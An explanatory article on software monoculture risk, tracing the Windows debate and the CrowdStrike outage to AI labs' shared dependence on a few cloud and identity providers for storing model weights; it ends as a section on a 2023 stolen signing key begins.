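# Monoculture risk from AI labs' dependence on a few cloud and identity providers

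## The software monoculture argument, from Windows in 2003 to CrowdStrike in 2024

In computer security, a software monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw or fault affects most of them. The term comes from farming and became familiar through a dispute over desktop computers that ran Windows. A similar concern now applies to the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Several of them train, store and serve their models on the same few cloud companies' computers, and they may sign in through the same few identity systems, so one break-in might reach them all. No theft of that kind is publicly known. This concern rests on an argument that security researchers have carried on for almost thirty years, and that argument needs some changes before it fits AI labs.

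### What a lab rents

A thief would want the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model outside the developer's control. The weights are stored as files on somebody's disks.

The disks often belong to a cloud provider, which rents out storage and processors to many customers. Each customer has a tenant, a separate area within the shared cloud, and tenant isolation stops one tenant from reaching another's data or machines. The provider also runs a control plane, the software that creates, configures and grants access to customers' resources. An identity provider, which may be the same company or another one, verifies users and programs and confirms their identity to other systems.

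When an engineer at a lab signs in to start a training run, the identity provider checks her credentials and issues an access token, a digital pass, usually signed, that identifies her and her permissions to other services. The control plane accepts the token, allocates the machines and attaches the storage that holds the weights. She never touches the hardware, which is convenient but requires a good deal of trust in the provider. An intruder who could forge tokens or issue commands to the control plane might not need to attack the lab. This would be a provider-level intrusion, a compromise of the provider's own systems rather than one customer's account. Whether it would expose every customer depends on how the provider has divided its systems internally and whether customers hold encryption keys that the provider lacks.

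### The case against sameness

Three computer scientists at the University of New Mexico gave an early warning about uniform computers in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997). They compared computers to ecosystems, which fire or disease can ruin more easily when a few species have crowded out the rest. Computers, they observed, have very little diversity. Manufacturers try to make every copy identical because identical machines behave predictably and are easier to debug and maintain. But a method that breaks into one of them will then work on every other machine with the same configuration. They did not present this as a discovery. Other researchers had already noticed that only a few types of machine were vulnerable to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

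The paper's argument was partly economic. If attackers had to tailor each intrusion to a single machine, most machines would not be worth attacking. Only sites with valuable information would still attract attacks, and those sites could adopt stronger protection. AI labs that store model weights are clearly such sites, so by this reasoning diversity alone would not be enough to protect them.

As a remedy, Forrest and her co-authors proposed randomising whatever the user never sees. In a small trial, they altered a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, to add 8 to 64 bytes of random padding to certain areas of memory. Copies of a program would then behave the same but have slightly different memory layouts. The padding defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program because the attack relied on the exact layout. In tests on two other programs, the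 slowdown was negligible.

Six years later the argument became political. On 24 September 2003 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned against Microsoft's power during the company's antitrust case, published *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security specialists. The report called the dominance of Windows a danger to society's infrastructure (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). Dan Geer, the lead author, was chief technology officer of @Stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft, and a day later he no longer held that job. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part in his departure, according to *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004). The trade group's quarrel with Microsoft is relevant when judging the report's remedies, but the reasoning about risk does not depend on it.

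That reasoning began with market share. The paper cited the research firm IDC, which put Windows at 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat.com, which put its market share above 97 percent. At those levels, a flaw in Windows was a flaw in nearly every desktop computer. The paper also argued that Windows had an unusual number of flaws. It estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones. Assuming that complexity grows roughly with the square of the volume of code, it concluded that they would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That figure applies a rule of thumb to a rough estimate, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

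A shared flaw becomes a disaster only if an attack can exploit it widely. Geer and his co-authors thought an attack could threaten a whole society if it hit something unique and indispensable, such as the computers behind air traffic control, or if it cascaded from one ordinary machine to the next. The worms Nimda and Slammer had recently cascaded through millions of Windows machines. A worm turns each victim into an attacker, and these two spread quickly because the next machine was so predictable. Microsoft was issuing a patch every six days on average in 2003, more than most users could keep up with, and the patch that would have blocked Slammer was six months old when the worm struck. Geer and his co-authors worried less about unique targets, because experts know where those are and can concentrate defences around them, and they believed advanced societies had largely done so.

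Engineers usually prepare for failure by keeping a spare. "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) accepts that spares work well against random faults, because a second server can carry on if a part wears out in the first. A spare does not protect against a shared flaw, since the attack that stops the first machine also stops the second. Using a different kind of machine or operating system limits that loss, just as a farmer who grows several crops does not lose everything to one blight.

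*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* argued that lock-in kept customers from diversifying their software, despite the benefits. Microsoft had tied its applications to its operating system through undocumented interfaces, which made it hard to replace any one piece with a rival's. Microsoft Office added social pressure, since people whose colleagues all exchanged Office documents more or less had to use Office too. Staying with Microsoft made sense for each customer, but their combined choices kept the monoculture in place.

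"CyberInsecurity" (2003) made its boldest proposal about market share, that no operating system should make up more than 50 percent of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. It gave no calculation for that figure. The paper also called for Microsoft to publish the specifications of its main interfaces, define future ones with other firms, and perhaps hold back each new version of Office until equivalent versions existed for Linux and the Mac. It argued that users harmed by a security flaw should be able to sue. It saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would replace one monopoly with two.

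### The objections and what survived them

*Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003) quotes a note by Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, who denied that using a variety of operating systems would help. He said that any popular operating system will attract attackers and that the real weakness is the connection between systems. Macintosh users had regularly suffered from viruses when Apple held a double-digit share of the market. Of the 29 advisories that the Computer Emergency Response Team had issued in the previous year, 16 involved Linux or other open-source products. A company that ran two operating systems would therefore have the problems of both.

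Geer replied in the same outlet that an all-Linux monoculture would be just as bad as a Windows one, because no amount of replication protects components that are all the same. He also did not dispute the point about popularity. Geer (2003) wrote in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop drew a near-monopoly of the attacks. He and Gartenberg were largely answering different questions. A company that adds a second operating system has more to maintain and more ways to be breached, but a country loses less to any one worm if its companies run different systems.

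Cost was the more persistent problem. In a reply printed beside Geer's column, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that an airline standardises its fleet to save on maintenance rather than buying every type of aircraft in case one has a design defect. Three years later, eWEEK's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* found that businesses were still betting that diversification would cost more than it returned.

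Marcus Ranum, another security expert, doubted that a monoculture existed, since every Windows machine has its own combination of patches, settings, firewall rules and antivirus software. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, answered that machines need not be identical to form a monoculture. They form one once common vulnerability passes a critical threshold, which people may recognise only after crossing it. Cloud customers fit Geer's definition better than Ranum's, because they may depend on the same sign-in service even though their systems differ in many ways.

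Geer also rejected the claim that his logic would condemn the internet's shared protocols. A protocol is an agreed way for separate systems to communicate, and many suppliers can write their own software for it. In his example of attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, the problem was a specification so complicated that almost everyone relied on the same code to handle it. By the same reasoning, labs that share a sign-in standard do not yet form a monoculture, though labs that share a supplier might.

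Geer's opponent at the 2004 debate was Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, who made little effort to deny the danger and mainly criticised the proposed remedy. Charney said that two operating systems with half the market each would change little, because attackers would learn to write for both. He argued that the world would need millions of operating systems, since Slammer had disrupted the internet after infecting less than 0.2 percent of the machines on it. The audience favoured Geer before the debate and, by a smaller margin, after it. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, raised his hand for both men. He wrote in Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate* that monoculture was dangerous and that its critics had no compelling remedy.

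Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later moved some way towards Charney's position. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considered monoculture dangerous but thought the analysis had treated computers too much like potatoes. Local differences between computers matter a lot: the Storm worm reached between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity takes money and expertise, and one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two managed by people with less expertise. A second operating system also adds little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America.

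The remedy that made headway was the one from 1997. Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would build code-scrambling into Windows Vista, and Geer spoke of "total vindication" in an interview for *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (Naraine, 2006). *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, by Birman and Schneider (2009; Fred B. Schneider of Cornell University, not Bruce Schneier), later argued that a monoculture combined with this sort of automated diversity is a sensible defence. Forrest and colleagues, however, expected random memory layouts to help mainly against attacks that overflow a program's memory. Mismanaged keys were a separate problem, and this limit matters for clouds because a forged access token works just as well however the memory is arranged.

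### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Twenty-one years after the report, many Windows machines did fail together, though no worm was involved. CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of attack. The company releases new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. At the time, it did not stage its other type of update, small configuration files that describe new attack patterns to look for.

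CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch in the number of inputs. A type of pattern that the company introduced in February 2024 defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the tests and early updates had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor did not inspect it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file containing a pattern that required the sensor to inspect that field. The company's validation program passed the file because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list, and the invalid read crashed Windows.

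An ordinary application that makes such a mistake closes, and the user opens it again. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the most trusted part of the operating system, where code cannot fail and restart that way. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security firms want to run there because a kernel driver has a view of the whole system, can load before much malicious software does, and is hard for an intruder to disable.

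CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) reports that airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights and that the outage also disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call systems.

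Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the faulty file, which protected only the machines that had not yet received it. On the others, the Falcon driver loaded early in startup, so a machine could crash again before it could fetch a corrected file, in which case staff had to repair it manually. Microsoft posted instructions and scripts for these repairs and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. By 29 July, ten days after the crashes began, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online.

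The outage supports the 2003 paper's argument about spares. A hospital whose backup server ran Windows and received the same CrowdStrike file had no working backup that morning, while Mac and Linux machines kept running. The outage also exposes a weakness in the paper's proposed cap, because a regulator who counted machines across the economy would have had little reason to worry about CrowdStrike. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines went down, but the damage was broad because, according to Microsoft, CrowdStrike's customers included enterprises that run many critical services.

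The 2024 CrowdStrike outage offers less support for the fear of cascading attacks. It was an accident in which no machine infected another and the faulty file stole no data. The fault spread from one vendor to its customers through a channel they had opened on purpose, so the vendor's role was more like a cloud provider's than a worm's.

It is also unclear whether diversity would have been the best cure. Raghavan and Schneier thought that releasing the update to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone would have prevented a major failure, and CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files. Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* (2024) adds that concentration protects against attacks every day, so the harm from one bad update should be weighed against that protection. But a staged release works because a crash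 among the first 1 percent of users is obvious, and an intruder using the same channel to copy files would take care not to cause one. A week after the outage, Geer drew a similar distinction in *It Is Time to Act* (2024), writing that redundant components make a random fault less likely to become a global one but an intentional fault more likely to.

### From copies of a program to a running service

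Microsoft sold copies of Windows, and each copy ran on a machine with its own owner, settings and update delays. A worm had to reach these machines one at a time, and Storm missed most of them. Labs that rent from the same cloud provider all depend on the one control plane that the provider runs. An intruder who controlled it would not have to spread from lab to lab, and would already have bypassed the defences that contain many of the local differences Ranum and Schneier counted on.

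Centralization also helps defenders, because a provider can repair its service once for everybody, whereas the owners of Windows machines left a six-month-old patch uninstalled. A control plane is also the kind of unique, valuable target that Geer and colleagues thought experts could guard. Schneier quoted Mark Twain's advice to put all one's eggs in one basket and guard the basket, and a large cloud company may well protect its systems better than a young AI lab could protect its own.

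But a shared provider is also a more valuable target. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models financial institutions whose AI agents all depend on one provider. In the model, the provider's value as a target grows with the number of dependents, and past a certain threshold a rational attacker concentrates on it. The parameters are illustrative, so the model gives no threshold for real clouds. For AI, the number of dependents may even understate a provider's value as a target, since a handful of labs could account for most of what an attacker wants.

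The labs' shared dependence on rented infrastructure is a separate risk from everyone else's dependence on the labs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers the second risk, in which hospitals, banks and schools rely on a small number of AI models, so a fault in one model can reach all of them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the infrastructure that the labs rent as more concentrated than the supply of models.

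The Windows debate and the CrowdStrike outage were mostly about availability, or whether computers keep running. With model weights, the greater fear is for secrecy. A lab can recover from a day without its cloud, but it can't retrieve a stolen copy of its weights by patching or restarting its systems. The theft may also go unnoticed, which would be the kind of failure Geer had in mind when he set "no silent failure" as the highest goal of security engineering.

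The need to keep weights secret also complicates the old advice to keep spares. A lab that stores a copy of its weights in a second cloud can keep running when the first goes down, but a break-in at either cloud could then expose the weights. Schneier had warned that a diverse network is open to attacks on any of its parts. Diversity across rival labs still has the benefit Geer wanted, because if each lab kept its weights with a different provider, a break-in at one provider would reach only one lab. Advice to diversify therefore has to specify whether it is meant for each lab or for the labs as a group.

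## Which AI labs share which cloud and identity providers

At the end of 2023, the leading American labs mostly used different cloud providers. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud, Google DeepMind used Google's own data centres, and Anthropic divided its work between Amazon and Google. A breach at Microsoft would have threatened OpenAI's weights but not Anthropic's. Since then, the labs have needed more processors than any one company would supply, so they have signed contracts with whichever companies had them available. OpenAI and Anthropic now both have contracts with all three hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). Anthropic and Google also both rent processors from SpaceX, whose xAI business competes with them.

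The labs do share providers, then. How much that matters for theft depends on what each provider holds.

### Where the weights are

In the simplest arrangement, a lab rents servers or a whole data centre and runs its own software there. The model's weights are on the rented machines during both training and use, because the processors must hold them in memory to update them or to answer a question. In June 2024, OpenAI described the security of its research systems, which it had built on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anyone who wanted to reach the storage for research weights had to get authorisation through Azure.

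A lab can also place a model inside a provider's own service. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI each offer models from many developers under one contract and one bill. According to its Bedrock documentation, Amazon copies each developer's model software into accounts set up for that developer, one in each region. Amazon's staff run these accounts, and the developer cannot access them. Amazon therefore holds the weights and controls the account that contains them.

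A cloud provider can list a model in its catalogue without holding a copy of it. When Claude appeared in Microsoft Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic told developers that the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and that Azure handled access and billing, so Microsoft could sell Claude without having a copy. Google describes Claude on Vertex AI as a managed service, which suggests but does not prove that there are copies on Google's machines.

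Sign-in services and office software normally don't contain model weights, but they hold passwords, permissions, messages and plans, some of which could help a thief reach the weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had read OpenAI employees' discussions on an internal forum in early 2023, without getting into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models.

Network edge providers are further still from a lab's model weights. A company such as Cloudflare receives a website's traffic, filters out attacks and unwanted bots, and forwards the rest. It may see users' questions and the model's answers, but a lab would have no reason to send it the weights because it does not need them.

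### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has described its suppliers in unusual detail because it was preparing to go public. Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a Form S-1, which sets out its finances and risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's Form S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic amended it several times within weeks, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November.

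Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments vary a good deal. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) counted $542–567 billion in the original filing, while Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) counted roughly $800 billion. The two may differ in what they included, since adding the SpaceX deals and data-centre leases that Forlini reported separately would bring her range to about $788–813 billion. The amendment of 2 November gave $895.4 billion for commitments of every kind. The amendment of 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion, with about half falling before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

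For shared exposure, the division among suppliers matters more than the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the terms for the three hyperscalers from the 2 November amendment. Forlini gives the maximum for SpaceX, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the notice dates.

| Provider | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
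| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to remedy it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or give up capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
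| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other |

Anthropic's minimum commitments to the hyperscalers total $276.2 billion, which it owes whether or not it uses the machines. This is a new form of the lock-in that Geer and colleagues described in 2003. A lab that lost confidence in a provider's security could move its weights elsewhere in days or weeks, but it would still have to pay for the unused machines. An intrusion at Amazon might count as a material breach, depending on the wording of the contract and who was at fault.

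Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work to different chips across its providers: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that this reduces its dependence on any one supplier. That seems right for shortages and outages, but the software also makes model weights harder to keep secret, because a model that can run on any of several clouds needs its weights on each of them.

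Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its models. Anthropic also warned in the filing that they might put their own computing needs first, and that they might learn enough about its business to help them compete. These are commercial worries, but they show how much a provider can infer from ordinary service records without anyone breaking in.

Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease dedicated sites for $125.2 billion in rent. Forlini reports that partners will secure the land and power and manage the data centres. A partner that replaces broken servers can touch the hardware, which is a separate risk, but it need not run the control plane, the software that grants access to storage. If Anthropic runs the control plane itself, an intruder at a hyperscaler could not use it to get into these sites.

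Much of the new capacity may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors noted that about $213.8 billion of the commitments in the 2 November amendment depended on conditions or carried rights to terminate, and nearly all of that money falls due after September 2027. The suppliers include Lambda and Nscale, which are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment lapses if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its building. Until such sites open, Anthropic will rely on the hyperscalers and SpaceX. Security researchers have only begun to test whether neoclouds separate their customers as well as the hyperscalers do.

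### Renting from a rival in Memphis

xAI built its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run its Grok models. It is now part of SpaceX, which signed an agreement in May 2026 to give Anthropic access to Colossus 1. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to the press release quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*.

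Anthropic's deal with SpaceX looked like a stopgap at first. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk called it a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX's June prospectus listed the price as $1.25 billion a month. By October, Anthropic was reporting two agreements that would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, more than the average monthly minimum it owes any hyperscaler.

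Google followed on 5 June, agreeing to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia processors, which it described as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, The Next Web reported. Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. So one operator now supplies machines for Grok, Claude and, if Google uses them as it described, Gemini.

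Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 to improve capacity, and serving a model there puts its weights on SpaceX's hardware. A lab can run older models at a rented site and keep an unreleased one in-house, and outsiders can't tell from a contract which models it has sent. Renting from a rival also doesn't necessarily let the rival read the disks. If Anthropic has taken all of Colossus 1, as 512 Pixels reported in its headline, Claude and Grok may not even share servers. SpaceX would still manage the building and perhaps the networks and management software that connect it to its other sites. Unlike a neutral provider, SpaceX has a commercial motive to look at the weights, but it also has a strong motive not to get caught. No public evidence suggests that it has tried.

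Even a relationship of this size can be hard to trace. SpaceX's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 list a "Customer B" that paid it $5,028 million, 34.5 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's accounts for the same quarter include $5.0 billion of short-term computing from an unnamed supplier. Neither company has publicly linked the two figures, although Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic. Outsiders have this much information only because both companies went public in the same year. OpenAI's private contracts have not been disclosed in this way.

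### The other developers

According to announcements by OpenAI and its suppliers, the company spread its work across five providers during 2025. In July it agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and added Google as a supplier for ChatGPT. By September it had contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, a neocloud. In October it committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing business. Days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon that covers training and serving models.

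Microsoft was the only hyperscaler offering OpenAI's proprietary models until 2026, when Amazon and Google began offering them too. Amazon and Google each have their own copy of the models if they host them the way Amazon describes for Bedrock, but they may have none if they only forward requests, as Microsoft at first did for Claude.

Google DeepMind trains Gemini on Google's chips in Google's data centres, so its main provider is its parent company. Meta also relies mostly on its own data centres, but it has agreed to rent capacity from others. In August 2025 the press reported that it had signed a six-year Google Cloud contract worth more than $10 billion, and in September it agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion through 2031. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so theft is a concern only for the models it keeps private. xAI trains at its own sites and began selling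 Grok through Microsoft in May 2025 and through Oracle in June. Mistral, a French developer, sells its models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and announced in 2025 that it would equip its own data centre near Paris.

In the table below, "machines" means that the developer rents or owns computers there, and "sold" means that customers can get its models through that company. The dates are announcement dates, except for Anthropic's and Google's rentals, where they show the contract period.

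| Developer | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Oracle | CoreWeave | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Machines (Nov 2025); sold (2026) | Machines (Oct 2025); sold | Machines (July 2025); sold (2026) | Machines (July 2025) | Machines (by Sept 2025) | |
| Anthropic | Machines (to April 2036); sold | Machines (from Nov 2026); sold (Nov 2025) | Machines (to July 2033); sold | | | Machines (from May 2026) |
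| Google DeepMind | | | Parent's own machines; sold | Sold (Aug 2025) | | Machines (from Oct 2026) |
| Meta | Sold (open weights) | Sold (open weights) | Machines (reported Aug 2025); sold (open weights) | | Machines (Sept 2025) | |
| xAI | | Sold (May 2025) | | Sold (June 2025) | | Parent's own machines |
| Mistral | Sold | Sold | Sold | | | |

A blank cell is weak evidence that a lab doesn't use a provider, because companies do not announce every contract. Even if the table shows that two labs rent from Amazon, their workloads may run in different states and on different chips, so an intrusion might reach only one of them.

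Google's column lists the most labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Meta rent machines from Google, which also owns DeepMind, so the weights of four leading developers may be on Google's systems at once. Amazon and Microsoft each serve two of the four. This overlap supports the original worry more strongly than general talk of "the cloud" does, because it shows where a single intrusion could matter most.

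Some developers are outside this group. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has described a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia processors built for its own use, and Alibaba trains and sells its Qwen models on its own cloud. American clouds offer DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek had already published those weights. An intrusion at Amazon or Google would therefore reveal little of what DeepSeek or Alibaba keeps private.

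### More providers, more overlap

As labs say, their additional contracts make each of them less dependent on any one supplier. But the contracts also increase the overlap between the labs' suppliers.

Suppose two labs choose their providers at random from the same six companies. If each picks one, the chance that they pick the same one is one in six. If each picks two, the chance that they share at least one is 60 percent, and if each picks three, it is 95 percent. Labs don't choose at random, and the true overlap is probably higher, because very few companies can supply processors by the hundred thousand and every lab ends up asking the same ones.

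OpenAI and Anthropic fit the pattern. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had one main provider and Anthropic had two, with none in common. The table now lists five for OpenAI and four for Anthropic, and they share three. An outage at one of these three should hurt each lab less than it would have when that provider carried most of the lab's work, but a thief now has more to gain from breaking into any of them.

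The overlap between labs' providers may not keep growing. Anthropic Direct could move some work out of the shared clouds if its partners differ from those that other labs use. A lab could also keep its most valuable model weights with one provider and send only older models to the rest. Customers would hardly notice this, and outsiders would struggle to confirm it.

### Sign-in systems

Far less is public about identity providers. Labs seldom name the services their staff use to sign in, which is reasonable because an attacker who knew the service would know where to begin. OpenAI is a partial exception. In its June 2024 description of its research security, it named Microsoft's Entra ID as the foundation of its identity system and said that Entra helped it verify risky sign-ins and detect unusual ones. OpenAI published that description before it added most of its current providers.

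Without comparable statements from Anthropic, Meta or xAI, outsiders cannot compile a table of identity vendors like the one for clouds. Several labs plausibly use the same vendor for staff sign-in, since there are few large vendors, but this is an inference. The "continue with Google" button on a chatbot's sign-in page doesn't show which vendor a lab's staff use, because it is for the public's accounts, which give no access to the lab's storage.

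OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on the access systems of Amazon, Microsoft and Google wherever they rent machines from those companies. Every hyperscaler runs its own system for deciding which people and programs may use a customer's resources, and a customer cannot rent machines without relying on it. A lab may have its staff sign in through another company first, but Amazon's system still makes the final decision about who can use Amazon's storage.

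### Outages as a test for hidden sharing

Companies rarely publish a full list of what they depend on. An outage sometimes reveals a shared dependency when services that seemed unrelated stop at the same time.

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted sites around the world. Amazon traced it to the automation that maintains internet address records for DynamoDB, one of its databases, in its northern Virginia region. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left the database with an empty address record, so other programs could not find it. Perplexity, an AI search company, went down and blamed Amazon. For about an hour and a half, some customers also could not sign in to their AWS accounts, because Amazon's sign-in system relied on DynamoDB.

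Four weeks later, a badly formed database query in Cloudflare's system for limiting bots brought down large parts of the internet for a few hours, Lawler reported in *Cloudflare explains Tuesday’s outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT*. The query produced a file too long for the software that read it, and the software crashed, much as CrowdStrike's had the year before. Visitors could not reach ChatGPT, and news reports at the time also listed Claude among the affected sites. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on different machines, but visitors reached both companies' sites through Cloudflare.

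The third case is harder to interpret. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Walker (2026) called this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Anthropic reported errors from about 13:23 UTC and said the effects had ended by 16:16. It attributed them to an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier. Grok's problems began at 13:30 and lasted about three and a half hours in some places. OpenAI said a routing error had kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from 14:43 until a fix at 15:17, and it later logged a second period of errors. These accounts come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

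SpaceX then confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents machines in Memphis, so Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason, but Anthropic had not said so when Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* appeared. The reported times do not settle the question. CircleID describes Grok as the earliest confirmed failure, although by the times it gives, Claude's errors started seven minutes earlier. A gap that small may reflect only how quickly each company noticed.

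OpenAI's failure fits a single cause least well, because the company gave its own specific explanation and its errors began more than an hour after the others'. Users also complained about Gemini that morning. Google's SpaceX capacity was due to build up through September, so Google could have been one of the affected partners, but it acknowledged no incident. CircleID notes that Ars Technica found no major incident on the public status pages of Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare when it checked. No company has confirmed a common cause for the three failures, and coincidence remains possible for at least one of them.

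If a failure in Memphis did take down both Claude and Grok, that would prove that the two depend on something in the same place, such as a power supply, a cooling plant or a network link. But controlling that thing would not necessarily let someone copy either company's weights. A power cut, for example, stops every server in a building without letting anyone read a disk. Cloudflare's failure is a clearer case because the shared component never held weights.

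Outage records can also fail to reveal shared systems that an intruder could exploit to steal data. If two labs rent from the same provider in different regions, a fault in one region will stop only one of them, so their outage records will look independent. But the provider may use one system to issue access tokens for both labs. An intruder who could forge those tokens might read both labs' storage without interrupting any service, so the theft would not appear on a status page.

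Of the three incidents, the AWS failure came closest to what a thief would need, because it affected the system that controls who can sign in. However, it locked out legitimate customers and did not let in anyone unauthorized. Stealing weights would require the opposite fault, in which a shared identity system accepts someone it should refuse.

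## How a flaw in a shared identity system opens many customers at once

Microsoft's sign-in systems have had such a fault at least twice in recent years. In 2023, spies used one to read American officials' email. In 2025, a Dutch security researcher found and reported another that could have made him an administrator in almost any organisation that signs in through Microsoft. Customers' strong passwords and careful settings made no difference in either case, because both faults took effect after the point where those precautions apply.

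### How a service checks a token

Before an engineer at a lab can open a file in the lab's cloud storage, she has to prove her identity to the identity provider. She types a password and then gives a second proof, perhaps by touching a small hardware key plugged into her laptop. This multi-factor login stops a thief who has only the password. A program that needs the file signs in with a certificate or a stored secret. The provider also applies any rules the lab has set for its own tenant, such as a ban on sign-ins from personal laptops.

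If she passes, the provider issues an access token, a short piece of text that contains her identifier, her tenant, the issuer's name, the service the token is for and an expiry time. The provider uses a private key, which is a long secret number, to compute a signature from the text, and attaches the signature to the token. It also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits the text but not to make a new signature. If someone alters a single character of the token, the signature no longer fits.

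Her laptop sends the token to the storage service, which never sees her password or her hardware key. The service has only the token to go on, so it needs to check several things besides the expiry time:

- whether one of the identity provider's private keys signed this exact text
- whether that key is valid for this kind of account, since a provider may use different keys for personal and company accounts
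- whether the token comes from the tenant that owns the file
- whether this user has permission to do what she is trying to do

The lab can protect its sign-ins only before the provider issues a token. An intruder who can forge a token, or get a service to accept the wrong one, skips the sign-in and is never asked for a second proof of identity. The lab can't fix this because the provider controls both the private key and the code that checks tokens, and it uses them for other customers too.

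A signing key that belongs to an identity provider can give access to many customers, but most stolen tokens and signing secrets give access only to the organisation they came from. In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, for example, intruders forged sign-in tokens with secrets they had taken from individual victims' own servers. In the 2023 breach of the support system at Okta, an identity provider, the intruder copied tokens from files that particular customers had uploaded.

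### The stolen signing key of 2023

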